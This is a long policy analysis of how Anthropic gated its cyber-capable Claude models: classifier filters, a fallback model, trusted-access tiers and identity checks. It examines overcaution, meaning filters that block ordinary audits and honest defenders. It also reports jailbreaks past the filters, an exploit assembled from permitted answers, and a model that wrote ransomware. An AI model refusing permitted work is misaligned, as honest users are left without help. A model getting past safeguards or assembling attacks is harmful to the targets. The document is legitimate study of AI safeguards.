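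An unpatched flaw that only defenders know about is not much more dangerous than one nobody has found. It becomes more dangerous if the list of known flaws leaks, or if maintainers spend so long on doubtful reports that they neglect urgent ones. Anthropic's main response is to put more effort into repairs. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

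### When a patch helps attackers

A patch protects only people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Madhavapeddy found that attackers can act on this within minutes, and a strong model makes it even easier.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that a browser uses to verify that a bank's website is genuine. The maintainers have released a patch, but manufacturers still have to add it to their products, and many owners then have to install the update. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, even if few people have installed it.

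This is a good reason to install updates faster, but a weak reason to keep strong models from defenders. If nobody repairs a flaw, an attacker may find it anyway, and users will have no patch to install. Anthropic also recommends protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Many patches arriving in a short time can still leave slow organisations worse off for a while, especially those without staff to install them.

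### Who is left out

Giving access to a short list of partners can protect many people, because companies such as Microsoft and Apple make software that so many people use. It does less for software that only one organisation uses. Apple won't scan the code of a small online shop, for example, so the shop's owner benefits from Project Glasswing only if a partner finds a flaw in a component that the shop also uses.

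The first list also missed some important defenders. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved than large technology firms. Most governments and central banks had no early access, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarises another outlet's reporting. The June expansion narrowed these gaps but did not close them. About 200 organisations then had access or an invitation, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

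Anthropic's OSS Scanner is free, but it is for established, critical projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. New projects typically do not qualify. Requiring this capacity avoids sending volunteers more reports than they can handle, but it also means the projects with the least capacity get the least help. Some of the people who coined "differential access" argue in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into better defences at the organisations that need it most. Money and engineers may help these organisations more than a stronger model would.

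### Who decides who counts as a defender

Anthropic selects the members, and it has commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are launch partners and also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. All three would belong on almost any list of important defenders, so their inclusion is not evidence of favouritism. Favouritism is harder to judge in the case of organisations that Anthropic turned down or never considered, because outsiders can't see how it chose.

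Shevlane anticipated this objection and argued that structured access need not concentrate power in technology companies, since a developer could let someone else decide who gets access, or a government could regulate those decisions. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run large projects of this kind. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the US administration should decide who gets full-strength tools, with verified and logged access for federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors.

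Governments know more about threats than a company does, as IAPS points out, but they also favour their own defenders and can cut others off. In June, a US export-control directive temporarily suspended all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would probably be fairer than either a government or a company, but the defenders' head start may be over by the time it is set up.

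### How long the head start lasts

The evidence from April and May mostly contradicts Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview was no better than other models. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, and this test did not depend on Anthropic's own counts. If Schneier is nonetheless right, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders no head start, because attackers could already use something as good.

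The lead was smaller for finding individual flaws. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. These overlaps weaken the claim that only Mythos could find these flaws. They also support fixing flaws quickly, because an attacker can probably find a flaw that two defenders found independently.

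Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that Garrity tracked. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, so it doesn't establish whether he is right.

Other models have improved quickly. The best score on CyberGym, a test of how well models find vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Attackers can also download open-weight models that proved capable in tests by Saebo and colleagues.

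### What this means for an unverified user

The argument for giving defenders a head start depends on a model having abilities that attackers' other tools lack. It justifies withholding those abilities from unverified users for a while, but gives little reason to refuse an ordinary audit that an open-weight model could do about as well.

In May Anthropic encouraged organisations to scan their own code with its publicly available models, but by October it had a stricter policy for unverified users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on its general models that "block most cyber work". The company is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. Verified professionals can apply for looser limits, and Glasswing members are moving into the same program. This leaves the small shop's owner worse off than is necessary to give defenders a head start,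 unless the public models find many flaws that attackers' other tools would miss.

A developer can also share what a strong model finds without letting people direct the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that since August, Mythos 5 has scanned code for Claude Security's business customers, who receive its output but not direct access to the model. The product explains each flaw and how to reproduce it. It also prepares instructions for a patch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. A thief could still load stolen code and learn its flaws, but could not tell the model to attack someone's network. Offering a limited version to individuals would reach many code owners who would never be on a list of important organisations.

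The case for restricting audits also weakens with time. As attackers get better models elsewhere, the harm added by helping one of them (*H*) falls, and the benefit to an honest owner (*B*) can rise because the owner needs to find the flaws before better-equipped attackers do. A developer that reserves its best audits for chosen defenders should therefore say what would end the restriction, such as the release of an open-weight model that finds most of the same flaws.

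## Claude Fable 5 and filters set to block some harmless requests

In June 2026 Anthropic released to the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic used filters to keep unverified users from the most dangerous abilities, and deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Three days later the US government restricted the model because researchers had found a gap in the filters.

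### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity filters, and released Fable 5 to everyone with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. The company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

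The filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a filter blocks a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they turn on this fallback.

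Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. This helps against attackers who split up their work, but only after the model has answered.

### How the filter works

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a two-stage filter. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a safety classifier, which is itself a language model. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results. Anthropic probably uses two stages to save money, since a probe costs far less to run on every request than a second language model.

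To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most. Automated attackers then searched for weaknesses, and Anthropic repeatedly added their attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible. Checking one file for flaws is very different, so the training may have improved the classifier's accuracy less on ordinary audits.

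At launch, Anthropic sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. A request to build a chain of exploits is harmful. An ambiguous request clearly concerns security but could come from a defender, and Anthropic's example is finding vulnerabilities. The filter was supposed to block ambiguous and harmful requests. As a safety margin, it also blocked requests that were probably benign but had a small chance of being harmful.

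The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only the margin, where the answers are mostly harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could release the model's other abilities widely.

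As the margin widens, the filter blocks more honest users for each additional attacker it stops. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security requests are malicious, and widening the margin raises the share of malicious requests blocked from 95% to 99% and the share of honest ones from 5% to 20%. The filter then blocks four more malicious requests and 1,485 more honest ones. If blocked users got no help, widening the margin would be worthwhile only if *H*, the harm of helping one malicious user, were more than about 370 times *B*, the benefit of helping one honest user.

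### What users lose when a weaker model answers

Blocked users of Anthropic's apps do get something, because Opus 4.8 answers them. Anthropic tested the underlying model, without filters, against Opus 4.8:

| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw that crashes an open-source program, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a short description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
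| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 is somewhat worse at finding flaws and far worse at exploiting them. If an honest owner's benefit is proportional to the OSS-Fuzz score and an attacker's harm is proportional to the Firefox score, the fallback preserves about 77% of the benefit and about 10% of the harm. With these figures, the wider margin in the example becomes worthwhile once *H* is about 95 times *B*, instead of 370. A good fallback therefore makes blocking harmless requests much easier to justify.

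This depends on attackers needing the model mainly for exploits. If an attacker wants only a list of flaws, falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces the attacker's gain by the same proportion as the owner's. The fallback is then never the best choice, because everyone should get the stronger model if helping does more good than harm, and nobody should get either model if it does more harm.

Opus 4.8 also has its own filters. It refused most of the proof-of-concept requests in Saebo and colleagues' tests, so some users whom Fable 5 redirects to it will still get no help.

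### The Amazon report and the export controls

Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

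Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work that the filter blocked out of caution.

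Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the researchers may not have tried it on harder targets. A more convincing test would have been to use the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic reports no such test, though it says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos.

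The end of the export controls doesn't show how serious the original problem was either. The government may have decided that it was minor, or that it was serious but the new classifier had fixed it. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The new classifier may have done little to protect anyone from the flaws in the report, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. It more clearly hurt honest users, because it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. After Fable 5 returned, users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company found the model unchanged,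 but found that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Which vulnerability searches Anthropic meant to block

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a more detailed policy with four categories of security work:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data, evading security software | Block |
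| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow; blocks are probably mistakes |

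This version divides vulnerability finding into categories based on how much Fable 5 adds to what an attacker could already do. The distinction makes sense because *H* includes only added harm.

But a filter can't apply this distinction from the request alone, because nobody knows what flaws the code contains before the scan. The filter can also check the model's answers, but it would then have to determine whether another model would have found each flaw.

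The fallback avoids this problem because a scan by Opus 4.8 can reveal only flaws that a widely available model is able to find. Sending every audit to Opus 4.8 would therefore enforce Anthropic's distinction without a difficult judgement about each flaw. But honest owners would never learn about the hardest flaws, which they are least likely to find by other means.

### A scale for how serious a jailbreak is

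Anthropic argues that the dispute over the Amazon report was harder to resolve because developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
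- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker learn the technique?

The sum of the scores determines a jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If attackers gain nothing over existing tools, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Assessors can raise the level if the total understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. For example, they might raise it for a narrow technique that revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

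The four factors multiply each other's effects, so a jailbreak does twice as much damage if twice as many attackers use it. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying harms if each extra point on any question multiplies the expected harm by about the same amount. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, which is consistent with that condition, but someone would have to check whether the points work this way.

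The scale improves on a simple count of under-refusals, which gives the same weight to every answer the filter should have blocked. The Amazon researchers found several failures by that count, but these would score CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. A developer with a high under-refusal rate could therefore cause less harm than one with a very low rate that includes a single disastrous jailbreak.

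Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw that month would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Comparing a model with current tools is the right way to judge what that model adds, but it can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each new model helped attackers slightly more than the last and soon counted as "widely available", no single jailbreak would score highly, even if attackers became far more capable over two years. To notice this, assessors would also need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

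Anthropic would also often grade failures of its own filters, and it benefits from low scores. The scale would be more credible if outside assessors applied it. Anthropic has at least invited outsiders to look for failures through a program on HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws.

### How often the filters blocked people

Published block rates for Fable 5 range from under 5% to nearly 100% because they measure different things. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Independent testers then ran the model on their own benchmarks, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects several of their results.

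| Source of the figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with any fallback, on any topic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index that fell back, mostly science questions | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that Fable 5 refused | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |
| Anthropic | Attempts to write browser exploits that the filter flagged | 407 of 410 |

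The Hacker News points out that Anthropic's figure of under 5% includes correct blocks, so it isn't a rate of mistakes. The figure is also a poor measure of how the filter treats people who ask about security, because most sessions are about something else. If 3% of sessions concerned security and the filter blocked all of them, the overall rate would be only 3%.

Vals AI's scores show that an average can hide the effect. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Someone who worked only on blocked topics would have got little from Fable 5 itself.

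Anthropic wanted a high block rate on the exploit-writing test, so the 407 flags are a success for the policy. But the filter took an average of 27 turns to flag each attempt, and an attacker could have gotten some useful work from the model by then. In a separate test where the filter blocked requests outright, the model made no progress on the attack tasks, according to The Hacker News.

None of these figures gives the over-refusal rate for code audits. To measure it, someone would have to collect honest audit requests that Anthropic meant to allow and count how many the filter blocked.

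### How the filters changed

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with a more permissive rule for audits. Anyone can now ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code, but its filter still blocks searches for them in compiled programs. Anthropic explains in the system card that attackers often lack the source code, so searching a compiled program is more commonly an offensive technique.

Distinguishing users who have the source code from those who don't is useful because it depends on what users have, not what they claim. Suppose that 1% of people who ask for a vulnerability search are malicious, and that 95% of the honest ones have the source code but only 20% of the malicious ones do. The malicious share is then about 0.2% among people with the source code and about 14% among those without it. The distinction doesn't stop attackers who have stolen the code or downloaded open-source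 code. It also excludes honest researchers who test closed-source products.

The change was probably also made because other models could find flaws by then. Claude Opus 5, which was already publicly available, found a crash in 79.4% of the OSS-Fuzz tests, compared with 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. Blocking Fable 5.1 from finding flaws in source code would therefore have done little to hinder attackers, who could get similar help elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 was still much better at writing exploits, with a success rate of 98.0% on the Firefox test, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's filter still blocks exploit writing.

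The new rule also permits some proofs of concept. When the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, the model identified known flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic's policy allows. It produced no working exploits. The evidence on partial answers supports a similar policy.

Anthropic's October statement that its general models "block most cyber work" is compatible with this rule, because most other offensive work is still off limits. But it could easily mislead the owner of a small shop into thinking Fable 5.1 won't check their code.

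The more permissive rule does not seem to have made the filter easier to defeat. Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and sent over 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by combining its answers to permitted requests with the work of a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results unaided. If so, the permitted answers gave the testers no important advantage, but the sessions still confirm that a filter can approve every piece of an attack.

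Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at attacks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, paddo reports. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters interrupting tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The two models are otherwise identical, so the gap measures only the filters' effect. If Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks and completed some of them, the filters must have interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks.

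The filters improved again in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong. If the new filter still blocks every harmful request the old one blocked, at least 55% of the old one's blocks in those tests were unnecessary. Anthropic also retrained Fable 5's biology filter after consulting experts, and says it now blocks far fewer benign requests.

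### Whether the wide margin was worth its cost

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, raises the concern that shutting down Fable 5 would harm the people the shutdown was supposed to protect. This is a stronger objection to the export controls than to the filters. Fable 5 was already sending most security work to Opus 4.8, which the export controls did not cover, so ordinary defenders probably lost little security help. The Glasswing partners lost more because their version had no such filters.

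Critics of the filters object that users can't tell how much of the model's ability they will get. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* adds that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a published score may soon be out of date. Even professional testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered in Claude Code. A programmer could therefore mistake a clean report from Opus 4.8 for evidence that the stronger Fable 5 had found nothing.

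Anthropic replies that the realistic alternative was no general release, because it would not offer Mythos-class abilities to the public without adequate safeguards. Ordinary users would then have had only Opus 4.8. With the filters, they had Fable 5 for more than 95% of sessions and Opus 4.8 for parts of the rest. For people using Anthropic's apps, this is clearly better than no release, apart from the interruptions and the 30-day storage of their data. Developers whose software received a refusal could turn on the fallback or keep using Opus 4.8.

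This reply justifies releasing Fable 5 with filters, but it doesn't show that the margin had to be so wide, since Anthropic could have released the model with a somewhat narrower one. By November it was blocking far fewer requests with safeguards that it considered just as strong, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks had protected no one. But Anthropic couldn't have used the November filter in June, because it first had to retrain its classifiers, and mistakes on real traffic help to show what needs fixing.

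A cautious start was therefore reasonable, as long as Anthropic measured the mistakes and reduced them quickly. It has done this fairly well for source-code audits. Anthropic's decision to make the filter stricter after the Amazon report is harder to defend. By its own account, many other models could give the answers in that report, so the extra interruptions added little security. They may still have been worth accepting if the government would not otherwise have let the model return.

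## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

People whose legitimate security work runs into Anthropic's filters can apply to the company's trusted-access program, the Cyber Verification Program. Applicants have to prove who they are and describe what they do.

### One level of access, from April 2026

Anthropic launched the program on 16 April 2026 alongside Claude Opus 4.7, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a site about application security. It was free, covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, and had one level of access.

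Under the original rules, set out in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval unlocked high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building attack tools. An approval email from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), gives basic penetration testing and bug bounty work as examples. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, remained blocked after approval. Each approval covered one account, so a team with several accounts had to apply for each.

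In June, Anthropic said it wanted to offer Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks through the program. On 6 October, it merged the program with Project Glasswing and replaced the single level with three tiers.

### Three tiers since October

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models in those families.

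| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
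| Users | No default limit for organisations; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on, and malware protection on managed devices |
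| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

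The largest difference in access is between the first two tiers. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports Anthropic's results on CyScenarioBench, a test of multistage attacks. The filters stopped the generally available model at the first prompt every time. They blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

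These results suggest that Defense Access gives little help to someone planning a full attack, though with only 50 attempts, the true share that gets past the filters could be from about 2% to 19%. The test did not measure over-refusal, so a malware analyst would need a different one to find out how often the filters will interrupt permitted work.

### What no tier allows, and what needs no approval

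In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent. A verified penetration tester who says the code is stolen should therefore get no help with it.

Unverified users can still ask the general models to review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts by urgency. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed "finding vulnerabilities in your own source code", a phrase Anthropic has since removed. Anthropic may only have been shortening the list, since Fable 5.1's filter allows such searches and "review code" could easily include them. But the old wording was more useful to the owner of a small shop, who can't tell from the new wording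 whether auditing their own code requires an application.

### Three applicants

Someone who maintains an open-source library alone can apply for Defense Access as an individual, but needs a paid plan, a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic counts bug bounty work and coordinated disclosure as permitted internal use if the person does them independently and not for a client.

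The main benefit for a maintainer is help confirming whether a reported flaw is real, which takes up much of their time. In return, the maintainer gives up anonymity and lets Anthropic store the conversations. They can't get Red Team Access as an individual, however skilled they are, so they still can't get help developing a full exploit.

It is less clear whether a beginner bug hunter could join. Claims Journal and Todd describe eligible researchers as having a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's current page lists individual researchers and bug bounty hunters without that condition.

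A small penetration testing firm belongs in Red Team Access. It can qualify with any one of these in its own name:

- a listing as an organisation that may assign CVE entries
- full membership in FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams
- a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw
- a recognised testing accreditation

A firm that has none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. A new firm therefore has to wait, and a freelancer can't meet the requirement for two testers.

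Red Team approval alone is of little use to such a firm because it covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test a client's systems, the firm needs a second approval, which it can request only after receiving the first and which takes about another week. The firm's staff must operate the model themselves and may give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. A firm that serves clients without this second approval can be removed from the program.

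Anthropic explained in August that someone with direct access can try to steer a model towards harm, while someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity. This is a good reason to stop clients from prompting the model, but a weaker reason to make an approved testing firm apply twice, since the firm's own staff operate the model either way. The second application does let Anthropic ask how the service runs and which company officer is responsible for it.

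A bank's in-house red team, which attacks the bank's own systems to test them, also belongs in Red Team Access but needs only one approval. The bank must prove it has a security program, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty program that has paid researchers for at least a year. It names the team, its leader and its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies testers' certificates, published work or a redacted internal report.

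The bank can later add only people from the team it named. On the API, every administrator of the bank's account counts toward the limit of 75. If the bank exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until the count is back to 75 or fewer.

The bank may also have to let Anthropic retain its conversations. Some companies have a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic keeps none of them. The bank can keep such an agreement only for internal work in the program, and only if it already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models.

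Anthropic is developing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 24 November. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

### Blocks before and after approval

The best-known complaint comes from ./techtipsy, a product engineer, in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). He asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a project he was working on. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He objects to having to hand over a passport, wait days for an answer and lose any data-retention exemption to get permission to protect his own service. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

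Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, notes that the post drew more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, but that it describes one person's experience and doesn't name the Claude model. If the block interrupted the repair, it was probably a mistake, because Anthropic says that patching needs no approval. If Claude was trying to prove that the flaw was exploitable, the filter may have worked as Anthropic intended. The engineer says he has run into this second kind of block before, when he wanted to know whether public proofs of concept would work against his services.

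Some organisations can keep their data-retention exemption, so he is wrong that everyone forfeits it. His strongest point is that criminals could also have used GLM 5.3, without asking for approval.

Other applicants had less trouble. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a red teamer's account of being blocked in April after asking about new settings in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, and getting approval a few days later.

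That red teamer complains that the program was too lax. He calls the verification process not "exactly robust" and reports that Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware for him afterwards, which Anthropic prohibits even for approved users. His test predates the October rules, and one user's test can't establish how often this happened. It does suggest that loosening the filters for dual uses also weakened them for prohibited ones, and the two are harder to separate in practice than in a written policy.

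Anthropic acknowledged on the original program's page that it would sometimes decline eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked, and it offered a form for reports and appeals. It now tells rejected applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. It tells approved users to check that their administrator has turned on access and that the work falls within their tier. Cornelißen adds that under the usage policy in force since 12 November, a block does not by itself count as a violation. This matters to honest users, who might otherwise worry that repeated blocks would get them banned.

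None of these help pages gives the number of applicants, the share Anthropic approves or the share of rejections it later reverses. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether wrongful rejections are rare.

### What verification costs honest users

In April, Anthropic announced that some features would require a passport or similar document, and users worried about how it would store and use their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at them when necessary, such as during an appeal, but doesn't copy them or use them to train models. Both companies may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand.

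These limits are reasonable, but they don't remove the risk of a leak, which now depends on Persona's security as well. A bank's employee loses little by showing a passport, but someone who investigates a government's spyware may have good reason not to link their name to that work.

Stored conversations may be the larger drawback for companies, because they can contain unreleased code and details of unfixed flaws. The program also requires, by default, that people be able to review conversations that the automated systems flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters.

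Some applicants can't join the program whatever they disclose. In its first October rules, Anthropic said it considered an organisation's legal environment, the risk that the organisation could be compelled to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Location is relevant because a government could force a local company to share its account, but a hospital's security team can't change which country it is in to qualify.

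Individuals may also have lost some permissions in October. The original program could unlock basic penetration testing for any approved account, but the new one reserves it for organisations. People approved under the original program keep that approval on the older models, so an independent tester could have wider permissions on Opus 5 than on the newer Opus 5.5.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the further concern that access to the strongest models is now a competitive advantage in the security industry, and AI developers decide who gets it. Anthropic also sells its own scanner, Claude Security, so it may be deciding on applications from competitors. The program's published entry rules are a clear improvement on Project Glasswing, whose selection process outsiders could not see. But Anthropic does not promise to approve everyone who meets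 the rules, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

### What an identity check can prove

A passport and a selfie are good evidence of who someone is. A business registration is evidence that a company exists, and a CVE credit is evidence that the applicant has found a real flaw and that it was published.

None of them proves authority over a particular target. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone approves each test in advance, but this is a promise about future tests, and the rules don't require Anthropic to see each approval. Verification is even weaker evidence of authority for a code audit, because a maintainer with Defense Access has the same verified status whether they upload their own codebase or a stolen one.

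Identity checks can still reduce misuse, mainly by deterring it. A thief who has shown a passport risks having Anthropic connect the stolen code to their name and give that name to the police. This should discourage someone tempted to misuse a former employer's files. It will do much less to deter a spy protected by their government or a criminal using someone else's documents. The red teamer compares the program to the checks that banks make on customers. Besides verifying identity, banks establish what a customer's normal activity looks like and watch riskier customers more closely.

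### How Anthropic covers what the checks miss

Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring to protect against verified users who turn malicious. It can search stored conversations for an attack spread over many requests, then narrow or withdraw the user's access. This works better against long operations than against a single audit of stolen code. If an organisation has zero retention, investigators also have no stored conversations to search afterwards, though Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could largely close this gap if it works as planned.

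Limits on the number of users reduce the chance that someone in an approved organisation misuses the access or loses control of an account. Suppose that each user has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so in a year. For *n* users, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 12% for 25 users, 31% for 75 and 92% for 500. The strictest limits apply to the most dangerous tiers, which makes sense. Defense Access has no default limit for organisations, so a large company there will probably have a compromised account at some point, but the thief would still face filters on most offensive work.

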